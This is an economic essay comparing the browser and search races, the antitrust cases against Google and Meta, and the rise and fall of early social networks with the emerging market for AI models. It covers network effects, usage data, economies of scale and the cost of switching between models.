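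Winning the browser race brought Microsoft little. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) recounts that Internet Explorer lost ground over the next decade to more innovative competitors, and that by the time Google released Chrome in 2008, smartphone apps were taking over much of the browser's role. Netscape's investors made money even though Netscape lost the race. AOL agreed to buy the company in November 1998 for $4.2 billion in shares, which had risen to about $10 billion when the sale closed in March 1999. In 2003 Microsoft paid AOL $750 million to settle a lawsuit over Netscape. On the scale of four outcomes, Netscape was bought at a gain to its investors.

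Wilson's point needs one qualification, because the browser later mattered a great deal for keeping the search market. Google paid Apple large sums for the default search box in its browser, and Chrome now carries another fifth of American queries. The browser was the wrong thing to compete for in 1997, but it was valuable ten years later, when its owner could send searches somewhere profitable.

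Battelle wonders whether Wilson is off by a decade, and suggests that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may be closer to CompuServe and the early AOL, closed online services of the 1980s that the open web displaced. He reasoned that in December 2025 a chatbot could write an essay but could do little for its user on other companies' websites, many of which blocked automated visitors. AI agents have become far more capable since, but online shops can still block them. He also sees no modern counterpart to the link, because large platforms now restrict access to the most valuable data. If he is right, it is harder for a newcomer to repeat Google's late entry, even if the incumbents have weaknesses.

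### The search case and AI chatbots

In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that go with it. He did not find that Google had become dominant illegally. He distinguished growth through a better product, which is lawful, from contracts that shut rivals out of the best channels and denied them the users they needed to improve. Google's share of American queries rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020.

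It is hard to tell how much of that share Google owes to the contracts, because its exclusive deal with Apple dates from 2005, before even the 2009 figure. Google argues, in court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the engine that gave their users the best experience and themselves the most advertising money. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Google paid $26.3 billion a year. Google presumably paid partly because Apple could have sold the default position to someone else, and partly because it believed that many people would use whatever search engine came with the phone.

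In its September 2025 remedies ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts and limited payments that depend on default placement to a year at a time. Google must also share part of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own. The order lasts six years. The court refused to make Google sell Chrome. It also refused to stop Google from paying for placement, mainly because the companies that receive the money would suffer, some of them cripplingly. Mozilla, which grew out of the published code of Netscape, a loser in the browser race, gets most of its revenue from Google, the winner in search.

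Little had changed in practice by May 2026. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), the remedies took effect on February 3, but Google hadn't yet had to hand over any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors. Google has appealed to get the whole verdict overturned. The government and the states have appealed to get the ban on payments for default placement that Mehta refused. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as saying that without the ban Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026.

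AI changed the case halfway through. No witness at the trial in late 2023 described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, although ChatGPT was almost a year old. The first witness at the remedies hearing did. The court found that chatbots were "not yet close" to replacing search engines, but that tens of millions of people were using them to look up things they used to search for, so it extended the remedies to chatbots. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini app either, and AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can qualify for Google's data.

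The court also called the AI market highly competitive. Developers kept overtaking one another, newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI had reached the top ten within months, and investors were supplying plenty of money. Much of this rests on testimony from Google's executives and its expert witness, who had an interest in persuading the judge that the market needed no protection. But the head of ChatGPT agreed that the competition was intense, even though OpenAI stood to gain from strict remedies against Google.

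Search could also give Google an advantage in AI. A chatbot needs a search engine to check facts and to learn about anything that happened after its training. OpenAI asked Google to supply one, Google declined, and OpenAI began building its own index. In 2000 the established company had been the customer, when Yahoo hired Google, then a newcomer, to supply its search results, and Google later overtook it. Google's AI summaries, which now appear above many search results, raised the number of American queries by 1.5% to 2%, so AI at first made Google's search slightly more popular. The Justice Department argues that the chance for competition may close if Google can also spend its monopoly profits on making its AI products the default.

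### What the owners got

The table lists the nine main search engines and portals of the late 1990s whose technology, audiences or money were comparable to their rivals'. It includes survivors so that it doesn't show only failures. It leaves out smaller engines that larger ones absorbed early, such as HotBot, which Lycos bought in 1998. The values are approximate, and buyers paid most of the purchase prices in shares that later fell.

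| Company | Peak value or purchase price | Later sale | Main causes of decline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista | $2.3 billion for 83%, from CMGI, 1999 | $140 million, to Overture, 2003 | Crash stopped its flotation; users left for Google | Sold for a fraction |
| Excite | $6.7 billion, from @Home, 1999 | Bankrupt in 2001; the portal fetched $10 million | Debt and the crash | Wiped out |
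| Lycos | $12.5 billion, from Terra Networks, 2000 | $95 million, to Daum, 2004 | Crash and collapse of banner advertising | Sold for a fraction |
| Infoseek/Go.com | $2.1 billion for the part Disney didn't own, 1999 | Disney closed the portal in 2001 and swapped its shares for Disney's | Crash and heavy losses | Sold for a fraction |
| Inktomi | $25 billion, March 2000 | $235 million, to Yahoo, 2003 | Crash; loss of customers, some to Google | Sold for a fraction |
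| Ask Jeeves | About $190 a share, November 1999 | $1.85 billion, or $28 a share, to IAC, 2005 | Crash, then a recovery | Bought at a gain for those who paid $14 at the flotation |
| Yahoo | $125 billion, January 2000 | $4.5 billion for its websites, to Verizon, 2017 | Crash, a recovery, then Google and Facebook | Smaller but valuable, because it owned part of Alibaba |
| AOL | More than $200 billion, December 1999 | $4.4 billion, to Verizon, 2015 | Broadband replaced dial-up access | Sold for a fraction |
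| MSN/Bing | Never valued separately | Never sold | Late start on its own search engine | Smaller but valuable |

Only Excite's shareholders ended with nothing, but five of the other eight companies sold for a small fraction of what they were once worth. Shareholders in the same company could also fare very differently. Lycos's owners were paid in shares of Terra, a Spanish internet company. Those who sold at once made a fortune, only four years after Lycos had gone public, while those who kept their shares lost nearly all of it. AOL used its inflated shares to buy Time Warner, which gave AOL's owners 55% of a company with film studios, magazines and cable networks. Their shares still fell disastrously, but they would have had far less if AOL had stayed on its own.

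### The crash, the debts and Google

The Nasdaq index, which holds most American technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. If Inktomi had fallen only as much as the index, its $25 billion market value would have become $5.5 billion, but Yahoo agreed to buy it for $235 million. Internet shares generally did worse than the index, so the crash also explains part of the remaining gap. Inktomi also lost Yahoo and AOL as search customers to Google, which explains another part. But its larger business was selling software to telephone and network companies, which stopped buying when their own boom ended.

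Google was too small in those years to have caused most of Yahoo's decline. Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001, while Google's rose from $19 million to $86 million. Even if Google had taken all of its added revenue from Yahoo, that would account for about a sixth of the fall. The advertisers that disappeared were often other internet start-ups, which had been buying banner ads with their investors' money. That spending resembles the circular deals between cloud companies and AI developers that Grogan describes, and it ended abruptly when the investors stopped paying.

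Which companies survived the slump depended on how much they owed. @Home, which provided internet access over television cables, bought Excite in 1999, and the combined company kept buying other businesses. It paid $780 million for a greeting-card website and sold it two years later for $35 million. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2001, it owed more than $1 billion, and its creditors had to be paid before its shareholders, as at Company B. Yahoo's market value fell about as steeply, from $125 billion to under $5 billion by September 2001. But Yahoo had little debt and more than $1 billion in cash and investments, so it could wait for advertisers to come back.

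They did come back, and for a while Yahoo and Google rose together. By early 2006 Yahoo was worth more than $50 billion. Its second decline had much more to do with Google, whose ad auction earned more from each search, and later with Facebook, which took display advertising. In February 2008 Microsoft offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, and the board refused. By the end of that year Yahoo's shares were worth less than half the offer. In 2009 Yahoo agreed to use Microsoft's search results, so it was again buying search from a supplier.

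An investment outside the race rescued Yahoo's shareholders. In 2005 Yahoo gave $1 billion and its Chinese business in exchange for about 40% of Alibaba, a Chinese online marketplace. When Verizon bought Yahoo's websites for $4.5 billion in 2017, Yahoo's remaining stake in Alibaba, about 15%, was worth around $50 billion. Yahoo's shares were by then worth less than half their 2000 peak but more than ten times their 2001 low.

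Ask Jeeves recovered with Google's help. Its shares had fallen from $190 to below $1, and in 2002 it agreed to show Google's ads beside its own search results and split the proceeds. The deal came to provide most of its revenue, and in 2005 IAC bought the company for $1.85 billion. AOL earned money the same way, and in 2005 Google paid $1 billion for 5% of it, largely to keep AOL's search traffic. Neither company could match Google's search engine, but both had an audience that Google wanted. AOL declined because cable and telephone companies sold faster connections than its dial-up service.

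AltaVista is the clearest case of a search engine that lost to Google. It had been among the best, but in 1999 its new owner, CMGI, relaunched it as a portal just as Google was winning over people who only wanted search. The dot-com crash then ended its plan to go public, so it had neither the users nor the money to try again.

### The losers that still earn money

Cuban's figures for Bing and DuckDuckGo are too low for the United States. According to the Justice Department's brief, Bing handled 6% of American queries in 2020 and 1.3% of those on mobile devices, so his 1% or 2% is accurate only for phones. StatCounter, which measures the visitors that search engines send to websites, put Bing at about 4% worldwide and 7% to 8% in the United States during 2025, and DuckDuckGo at a little under 1% worldwide and about 2% in the United States. Cuban is right that Google won, as it still had around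 90% of the world market.

A small share of a huge market can be a large business. Microsoft took in about $13.9 billion from search and news advertising in the year to June 2025. That is roughly a fourteenth of the $198 billion that Google's search business brought in during 2024, but few companies of any kind have sales of $13.9 billion. Holding second place was expensive, though. Microsoft's online division lost money for years, and Bing didn't turn a profit until 2015, six years after its launch. A company without the income from Windows and Office would probably have given up. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing in February 2023, ahead of Google, but Bing's worldwide share rose by only about one percentage point in two years.

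DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, shows that a small search company can make a profit. It takes most of its results from Bing, so it never had to pay for a full index of the web. By 2021 its revenue had passed $100 million a year.

Some rivals beat Google in their home countries. In 2024, Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, had revenue of about $18 billion, Yandex in Russia had about $12 billion, and Naver in South Korea had more than $7 billion. All three totals include other businesses, such as cloud computing, shopping or taxis. Politics explains part of their success. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, though Baidu was already ahead of it. Naver built a collection of questions and answers written by Korean users, which Google couldn't easily search.

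Defaults mattered in Russia. After a 2017 settlement with the competition authority, Google had to let owners of Android phones choose their search engine, and Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose from under 40% to about half within two years. Mehta refused to order a similar choice screen because he didn't think the evidence showed that it helped competition. The Russian result is some evidence against his view, but Yandex was already strong and familiar there, which Bing isn't in the United States.

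Yandex kept its home market, but its foreign shareholders nearly lost everything. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trading in Yandex shares stopped in New York. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for a little over $5 billion, a price that reflected the discount of at least 50% that Russia requires from departing foreign owners. The parent kept a few small businesses outside Russia, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out computing power to AI developers. By late 2025 its shares had passed Yandex's old peak.

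## What became of the early social networks

Microsoft makes billions of dollars a year from the second-largest search engine. No company has done the same with the second-largest network for keeping up with friends. A search engine with 4% of the market can still answer your questions, but a social network is nearly useless to you if only 4% of your friends use it.

*Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) defines a social network site as a web service where people make a profile, list other users they know, and look through their own and other people's lists. Friend networks, such as early Facebook, are sites that people join mainly to keep up with people they already know.

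### SixDegrees and Friendster

SixDegrees, which Andrew Weinreich opened in New York in 1997, was the first site to fit the definition. It gained about 3.5 million members, but most had few friends on the internet, and early users complained that there was little to do after accepting friend requests. YouthStream, a company that marketed to students, agreed in December 1999 to buy it for about $123.5 million, according to a securities filing on CapEdge.

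A year later YouthStream shut the site. InternetNews' *YouthStream Media to Exit 2 Businesses* (2000) reports that the company expected to write off $150–165 million on SixDegrees and one other business. The loss fell on YouthStream's shareholders. SixDegrees had raised a little over $28 million, according to its former finance chief in The Wall Street Transcript's *James Lucchesi* (2001), so its backers did well if they quickly converted what YouthStream paid them into cash. YouthStream later sold its whole media and marketing unit for $7 million.

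More people were online by the time Jonathan Abrams, a former Netscape engineer, opened Friendster in March 2003. It had three million users by the autumn. Google offered $30 million for it. According to The New York Times' *Wallflower at the Web Party* (2006), investors talked Abrams out of selling by reminding him that Yahoo's founders had become billionaires after turning down a few million dollars each from AOL. The investors instead invested $13 million in Friendster at a valuation of $53 million.

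Friendster then became so slow that a page could take 40 seconds to load. Much of the delay came from a rule that users could see only the profiles of people connected to them by a chain of at most four friendships. If everybody has 50 friends, up to 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6.25 million chains of four friendships lead out from each user, and Friendster had to keep track of them while thousands of people joined every day. MySpace let anyone see any profile, so it didn't have to do this. But the rule probably doesn't explain all of the delay. In course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare from autumn 2003, a user reports that pages took 30 to 60 seconds to load, but only five or ten with the pictures turned off.

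Friendster's engineers could presumably have fixed this sooner if the people in charge had made them. Kent Lindstrom, an early employee who later ran the company, told The New York Times that the board preferred to discuss internet telephone calls, foreign languages and big advertising deals. The head of engineering served under three chief executives in a year. Abrams's friends blame the investors who pushed him out in April 2004. One of those investors says the job was beyond Abrams but concedes that the first board had little feel for the product.

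Friendster also quarrelled with its keenest users. Some had made profiles for celebrities, universities and their dogs, partly because adding a popular fake "friend" let them see more people's profiles. The company deleted these fake profiles, along with those of some real people who had used joke photographs, and expelled rock bands that broke the rules. Rumours spread that it would start charging. Users posted messages on Friendster urging one another to move to MySpace, which welcomed the bands.

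By September 2006 Friendster ranked 14th among social networking sites in America, and MySpace had more than 50 times as many visitors. Friendster's owners had already failed to find a buyer willing to pay $20 million. In early 2006 they refinanced it at less than a twentieth of its 2003 value, which left little for shareholders who didn't put in more money. It survived for years in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia, with 115 million registered accounts, until the Malaysian company MOL bought it in 2009 for $26.4 million. In 2010 Facebook paid MOL a reported $40 million for Friendster's patents alone.

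### MySpace and Facebook

Tom Anderson and Chris DeWolfe started MySpace in Los Angeles in 2003 to win over unhappy Friendster users. They added features that users asked for and let people redesign their pages by pasting in code. Teenagers joined in large numbers in 2004. Most had never used Friendster, so they had no friends there to leave behind. In July 2005 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to pay $580 million for MySpace's parent company.

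MySpace looked like a bargain for News Corp in 2006, when Google promised it $900 million over about three years for the right to sell its search advertising, and in 2007, when News Corp discussed swapping it for a quarter of Yahoo, a stake then worth roughly $10 billion. But Google's payments depended on traffic targets, so MySpace's managers had a reason to keep pages crowded with advertisements and to avoid redesigns that would let people do the same things in fewer clicks. MySpace also tried to build every feature in-house, which DeWolfe later regretted, while Facebook let outside developers add features from May 2007. Pages that users had customised loaded slowly and attracted spam. Reports of adults using the site to approach children frightened parents and brought lawsuits, though boyd and Ellison cite research suggesting that the fears were exaggerated.

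These explanations come largely from former MySpace managers, who have reason to blame News Corp. MySpace's growth had slowed before Facebook was open to everyone. MIT Technology Review's *How MySpace Is Antisocial* (2006) reports that MySpace's share of all web page views rose from 0.8% in October 2005 to 2% the following April, then stopped rising, though it notes that young people's summer holidays may be the reason.

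Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 for people with a Harvard email address, and more than half of the undergraduates joined within about a month. He then expanded to Columbia, Stanford and Yale, which already had student networks, reasoning that if Facebook could win there, it could win anywhere. He and his partners added other colleges as they could afford the servers, and so avoided Friendster's overload. Facebook admitted high-school students from September 2005 and everyone else a year later. In 2006 Zuckerberg turned down $1 billion from Yahoo, much as Abrams had turned down Google. Facebook overtook MySpace worldwide in 2008 and in America in 2009, and News Corp sold MySpace in 2011 for $35 million. By the end of that year almost 850 million people a month were using Facebook, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court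 for the District of Columbia, 2025).

### Bebo, Orkut and Google+

Michael and Xochi Birch launched Bebo in 2005, and it became very popular in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. AOL bought it for $850 million in March 2008, as Facebook was overtaking it in Britain. Two years later AOL said it wasn't willing to spend what Bebo needed to compete, and sold it, reportedly for under $10 million. Michael Birch bought it back in 2013 for $1 million.

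Google opened Orkut in January 2004 with an English-only interface, but Portuguese-speaking Brazilians soon outnumbered everyone else on it, and it later spread through India. It never caught on in the United States. Facebook passed it in India in 2010 and in Brazil at the end of 2011, and Google closed it in 2014.

By then Google had built a second network. Google+ opened in June 2011 with the backing of one of the world's richest companies, excellent engineers and hundreds of millions of people who already had Google accounts. For a time Google made people use it to comment on YouTube. In October 2013 Google counted 300 million people a month looking at its feed of posts, but in 2018 it admitted that 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds. Google closed the consumer version in April 2019, after discovering security flaws. The failure of Google+ despite these resources is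 the best evidence that Facebook's advantage lay in the people who were already there.

| Network | Peak users | Price or closure | Main cause of decline | Outcome for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixDegrees | About 3.5 million members | $123.5 million, 1999; closed 2000 | Too few people had friends online | Bought at a gain to its investors |
| Friendster | 115 million accounts, mostly in Asia | $26.4 million, 2009; closed 2015 | Slow pages, quarrels with users, later Facebook | Sold for a fraction |
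| MySpace | About 76 million American visitors a month, 2008 | $580 million, 2005; $35 million, 2011 | Crowded pages, weak software, Facebook | First owners bought out at a gain; News Corp sold for a fraction |
| Bebo | About 40 million members | $850 million, 2008; under $10 million, 2010 | Facebook; AOL stopped investing | First owners bought out at a gain; AOL sold for a fraction |
| Orkut | About 35 million visitors a month in Brazil, 2011 | Closed 2014 | Users moved to Facebook | Wiped out, though Google hardly felt it |
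| Google+ | 300 million a month, by Google's count | Closed 2019 | Users' friends stayed on Facebook | Wiped out, though Google hardly felt it |
| Facebook | More than 3 billion a month | Never sold; its parent, Meta, was worth about $1.6 trillion at the end of 2025 | Still the leader, though TikTok has taken some of its users' time | Winner |

The founders and early investors of three of the six losers made money because a larger company bought them out before the decline was obvious. The buyers then lost money quickly. Bebo's value fell about 99% from its purchase price in 27 months. MySpace's $35 million sale price makes News Corp's investment look worse than it was, because Google also paid most of the $900 million it had promised. However, MySpace cost a lot to run.

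These seven are the networks that people remember, and the typical loser probably did worse. Hundreds of social network sites existed by 2007, as boyd and Ellison wrote, and small sites that closed without a buyer left few records. Seven cases are also too few to show how often early investors get out with a profit, particularly because Facebook contributed to most of the later defeats.

### Why one friend network won

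A simple model explains most of this record. Suppose that people can use only one network, and that each network is worth 10 points to a user multiplied by the share of their friends who are on it. A newcomer opens that is better designed, which is worth another 2 points. If a share *s* of the user's friends have moved to the newcomer, it is worth 2 + 10*s* to the user, and the old network is worth 10(1 − *s*). The user prefers the newcomer if

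2 + 10*s* > 10(1 − *s*),

which works out as 20*s* > 8, or *s* > 40%.

If 30% of your friends have moved, the newcomer is worth 5 points to you and the old network 7, so you stay. Some of the friends who left will come back for the same reason, and the newcomer shrinks. If 50% have moved, the newcomer is worth 7 and the old network 5, so you leave too, which gives your remaining friends a stronger reason to follow. The tipping point is 40%. Above it, people keep switching until the newcomer has everybody, and below it they return until the old network does, even though the newcomer is the better product.

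If a newcomer is better by *q* points, a user wants to switch once a fraction (10 − *q*)/20 of their friends has moved. Friendster's pages took 40 seconds to load, which gave MySpace a large advantage. If that advantage was worth 8 points, only 10% of a user's friends had to move before the user wanted to follow. Google+ looked much like Facebook, so its advantage was perhaps half a point, and nearly half of a user's friends would have had to move first. SixDegrees had no large rival, but if only one in twenty of a user's friends was online, even a monopoly network was worth just half a point to that user.

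A social network's appeal depends on the share of a user's own friends who have joined, and Facebook's campus launch took advantage of this. A few thousand students are a tiny fraction of the world, but they were most of the people a Harvard undergraduate wanted to hear from. Facebook could therefore pass 40% at one college at a time, without first persuading 40% of MySpace's users. This also explains why Friendster lasted so long in the Philippines and Orkut in Brazil, since a Brazilian user's friends were mostly other Brazilians. VKontakte is still ahead of Facebook in Russia, and China blocks Facebook, so Facebook never won the whole world.

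### Networks that survived beside Facebook

Most people can use both networks, however. Suppose a user keeps the old network, and opening the newcomer as well takes time and trouble worth 1 point. The newcomer still has a feature worth 2 points, and it may also connect the user with friends the old network can't reach. The user therefore gains by joining even if no friends have, so multihoming removes the threshold. This works only if the new feature is enjoyable without friends, like a feed of funny videos but unlike a photo album for relatives.

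The same arithmetic explains why one friend network replaced the others, although anybody could have kept accounts on two. Once nearly all of your MySpace friends are also on Facebook, MySpace adds only the few who aren't. If they are 5% of your friends, you gain half a point by opening MySpace and lose 1, so you stop visiting. You may never close the account, so a declining network can still report enormous numbers of registered users. Two networks can't easily last side by side unless they do different jobs or serve different people.

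| Network | What people mainly use it for | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Work contacts and job hunting | $26.2 billion, from Microsoft, 2016 |
| Twitter, now X | News and public argument | $44 billion, from Elon Musk, 2022; $33 billion, from xAI, 2025 |
| Snapchat | Private photos and messages between close friends | About $14 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Reddit | Discussion by topic, mostly under false names | About $40 billion at the end of 2025 |
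| Pinterest | Collecting pictures and ideas | About $17 billion at the end of 2025 |
| TikTok | Short videos, mostly from strangers | About $14 billion for the American business, January 2026 |

Two of these prices may not reflect market value. Musk controlled both X and xAI when one bought the other, so no outside buyer tested the $33 billion price. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold most of the app's American business under a law that would otherwise have banned it. A few months earlier, ByteDance had valued itself at more than $330 billion.

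Snapchat competes most directly with Facebook, because people use it to talk to their friends, and it has done worst of the six since its peak. Its shares were worth about $130 billion in 2021. It is smaller but still valuable, although it has never made an annual profit. Twitter's users mainly follow strangers, but they also build lists of accounts they would lose by leaving. In July 2023 Meta launched a rival, Threads, which let people bring over the accounts they followed on Instagram, and 100 million people joined in five days. A company that already owns a large network can start a new one well past the threshold.

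Offering something different doesn't guarantee survival either. Vine, which Twitter bought in 2012, showed looping six-second videos and had tens of millions of users. Twitter closed it four years later, before TikTok reached America with a similar idea. The table includes only networks that lasted, so an investor can't use it to estimate how likely a new one is to last.

### How Facebook bought its challengers

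Facebook could see that newcomers were able to get in because people used several networks at once. In a 2008 email that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later quoted, Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". In April 2012 Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which had about 30 million users, 13 employees and no revenue. In 2014 it agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp. Investors in both companies clearly gained from the sales.

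Snapchat's founders refused a reported $3 billion from Facebook in 2013. Three years later Instagram copied Snapchat's most popular feature, Stories, in which posts vanish after a day. Within eight months, more people were using Instagram's version than Snapchat itself. Snapchat is nonetheless worth several times what Facebook offered, but many investors who later bought its shares lost most of their money.

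These deals make it hard to tell how many networks the market had room for. If Facebook had not bought it, Instagram might have become a second large friend network, or it might have faded as Vine did. On the model above, it had a good chance of lasting, because most of its users also had Facebook accounts and it offered something Facebook then did badly, sharing photographs by phone. Facebook's later dominance came partly from buying rivals, so it is weaker evidence of natural tipping than it looks.

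### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC, which had allowed Meta to buy Instagram and WhatsApp, sued the company in December 2020. It argued that Meta had used those purchases to keep a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it defined as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025.

He first decided that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, because the law it sued under covers present and imminent violations. He accepted that friend networks might have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. But by 2025, only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, went to posts from friends. Most of the rest went to strangers' videos picked by software, which were almost identical to the videos on TikTok and YouTube.

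To define a market, courts ask whether a single owner of certain products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. Facebook is free, so Boasberg asked whether the owner could make the apps about 5% worse, for example with more advertising, without losing too much of people's time to TikTok and YouTube. He had no direct measurement of this, so he relied most on an experiment by the economist John List, whom Meta had hired as an expert. List tracked 6,000 people's phones, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour less they spent on Facebook or Instagram. That group cut its use by about two-thirds.

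List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. If somebody used to spend 10% of their phone time on TikTok and gave it 27% of the hours they took from Facebook, the ratio would be 2.7. For people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, and no other app was much above 1. So TikTok was a closer substitute for Facebook than Snapchat, which the FTC had put in the same market as Facebook. Meta paid for this work, but List assigned people at random, and events outside Meta's control gave similar results. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of similar countries, Facebook use hadn't changed and Instagram use had risen about 25%.

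Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, its share was 54%, which Judge Boasberg still thought too low for a monopoly, especially because it was falling.

The ruling doesn't contradict the tipping model, because the court wasn't deciding who had won the contest between friend networks. Facebook won that contest, but much of its users' attention then moved to videos, where friends matter so little that a newcomer faced almost no threshold. TikTok reached America in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Facebook's lead in friends didn't stop TikTok, but Meta's size helped it respond. Meta added a copy of TikTok, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021, and Reels is now the most-used part of both apps.

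The FTC has appealed. In August 2026, Meta told the appeals court that posts from friends make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5% in Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others filed briefs supporting Meta that dispute the FTC's account of how people use these apps and its reading of the law that lets it sue (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In October, the FTC again urged the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

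## Whether AI models share the features that concentrated search and social networks

People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there, but friends have little influence on which AI model somebody uses. A chatbot drafts your letter equally well if nobody you know has an account, so a slightly better newcomer can attract users immediately, without first reaching the tipping point that protected Facebook from Google+. Google kept its lead in search through data from its users, scale and default positions, and AI developers have some of these advantages too. The AI market of 2026 looks either crowded or highly concentrated, depending on what you count.

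### Network effects and data from users

AI models have some weak network effects. Programmers share tools and instructions written for a particular model, and companies can more easily hire people who already know a popular one. The OECD lists network effects as a risk among applications built on AI models, but not among the models themselves. Network effects among models could become stronger if AI agents start to deal with one another, say to arrange a delivery between two companies, and work best with agents from the same developer. A common standard would remove that advantage, as it did for telephones.

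Google learned from every search which results people clicked. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that AI will work similarly, because the developer with the most users collects the most recent and relevant data, improves its model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that developers no longer depend on such data. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more text written by people. Now they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which they can do without customers because engineers build practice environments with results that a computer can check. For example, they might give a model a faulty program and a set of tests. The model tries thousands of repairs, and training reinforces whatever led to the ones that pass.

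OpenAI's experience supports them. ChatGPT has had far more users than any other chatbot since late 2022, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses. The large developers also generally promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, so the customers who pay most may contribute the least training data. But usage data probably still helps with qualities that no automatic test can judge, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful. A developer with a popular coding tool can also see where the tool tends to get stuck and use that to decide which practice environments to build next. Anthropic's strength in coding may come partly from this.

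### Economies of scale

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training a model, and running it costs half of their revenue at current prices. One has revenue of $50 billion, so training takes 20% of its revenue and it makes a profit of $15 billion. The other has revenue of $5 billion, so training takes 200% of its revenue and it loses $7.5 billion. If the larger developer then cut its prices by a fifth and sold the same amount, it would still make a profit of $5 billion.

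The two leading companies had fairly similar costs in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic had much more revenue to cover them. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), so its costs were about $21 billion. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts that loss at 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, which implies that it spent about $17.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the companies keep their accounts differently and OpenAI also serves more than a billion people who pay nothing.

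Goldstein and Salib think that the fixed costs of AI are small relative to its market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025, which puts training at about 8% of revenue. But like the $6 million quoted for DeepSeek's model, the $1 billion covers only a single training run. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives a broader estimate in *2026* (2026), its annual report on business spending. According to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the firm estimates that developing models costs $102.5 billion a year and that businesses spend $176.8 billion on using AI. Development costs therefore equal 58% of business spending, and a small developer can't easily pay its share.

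A developer that is content to stay behind the frontier can spend much less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion today would cost $1.25 billion in two years, or 25% of the annual sales of the smaller developer in the example. Goldstein and Salib add that ability rises slowly with computing power. If performance grew with the tenth root of computing power, for instance, doubling it would take about a thousand times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79% of the leader's performance, which may be good enough for a customer-service chatbot.

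The OECD's price index for language models of a given quality also fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Customers don't necessarily spend less, because an agent working through a task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

Open-weight models are cheaper still. According to 岳, companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for them in 2026 and about $0.70 for closed models. That year, open-weight models processed 19% of American companies' tokens but received only 4% of their spending on models. The price difference accounts for this gap, since 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million and 81% at $0.70 put about 4% of the money into open-weight models. A year earlier, they had processed 11% of the tokens and received 6% of the spending. Chinese models, mostly Moonshot AI's Kimi, received 89% of the spending on open-weight models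 in 2026.

Many companies evidently pay five times as much per token for a closed model as they would for a cheaper one. They may trust the supplier more, or need a more capable model for their hardest work.

### Switching and using several models

Moving a program from one AI model to another can be as simple as changing the line of code that names the model, although a careful company will retest everything. Many companies switched in 2024. In a report that Willison (2024) quotes, Menlo Ventures found that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50% to 34%, while Anthropic's had doubled from 12% to 24%. Some companies had left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Security and safety were the most common reasons for switching, at 46%, and price, performance and new capabilities were nearly as common.

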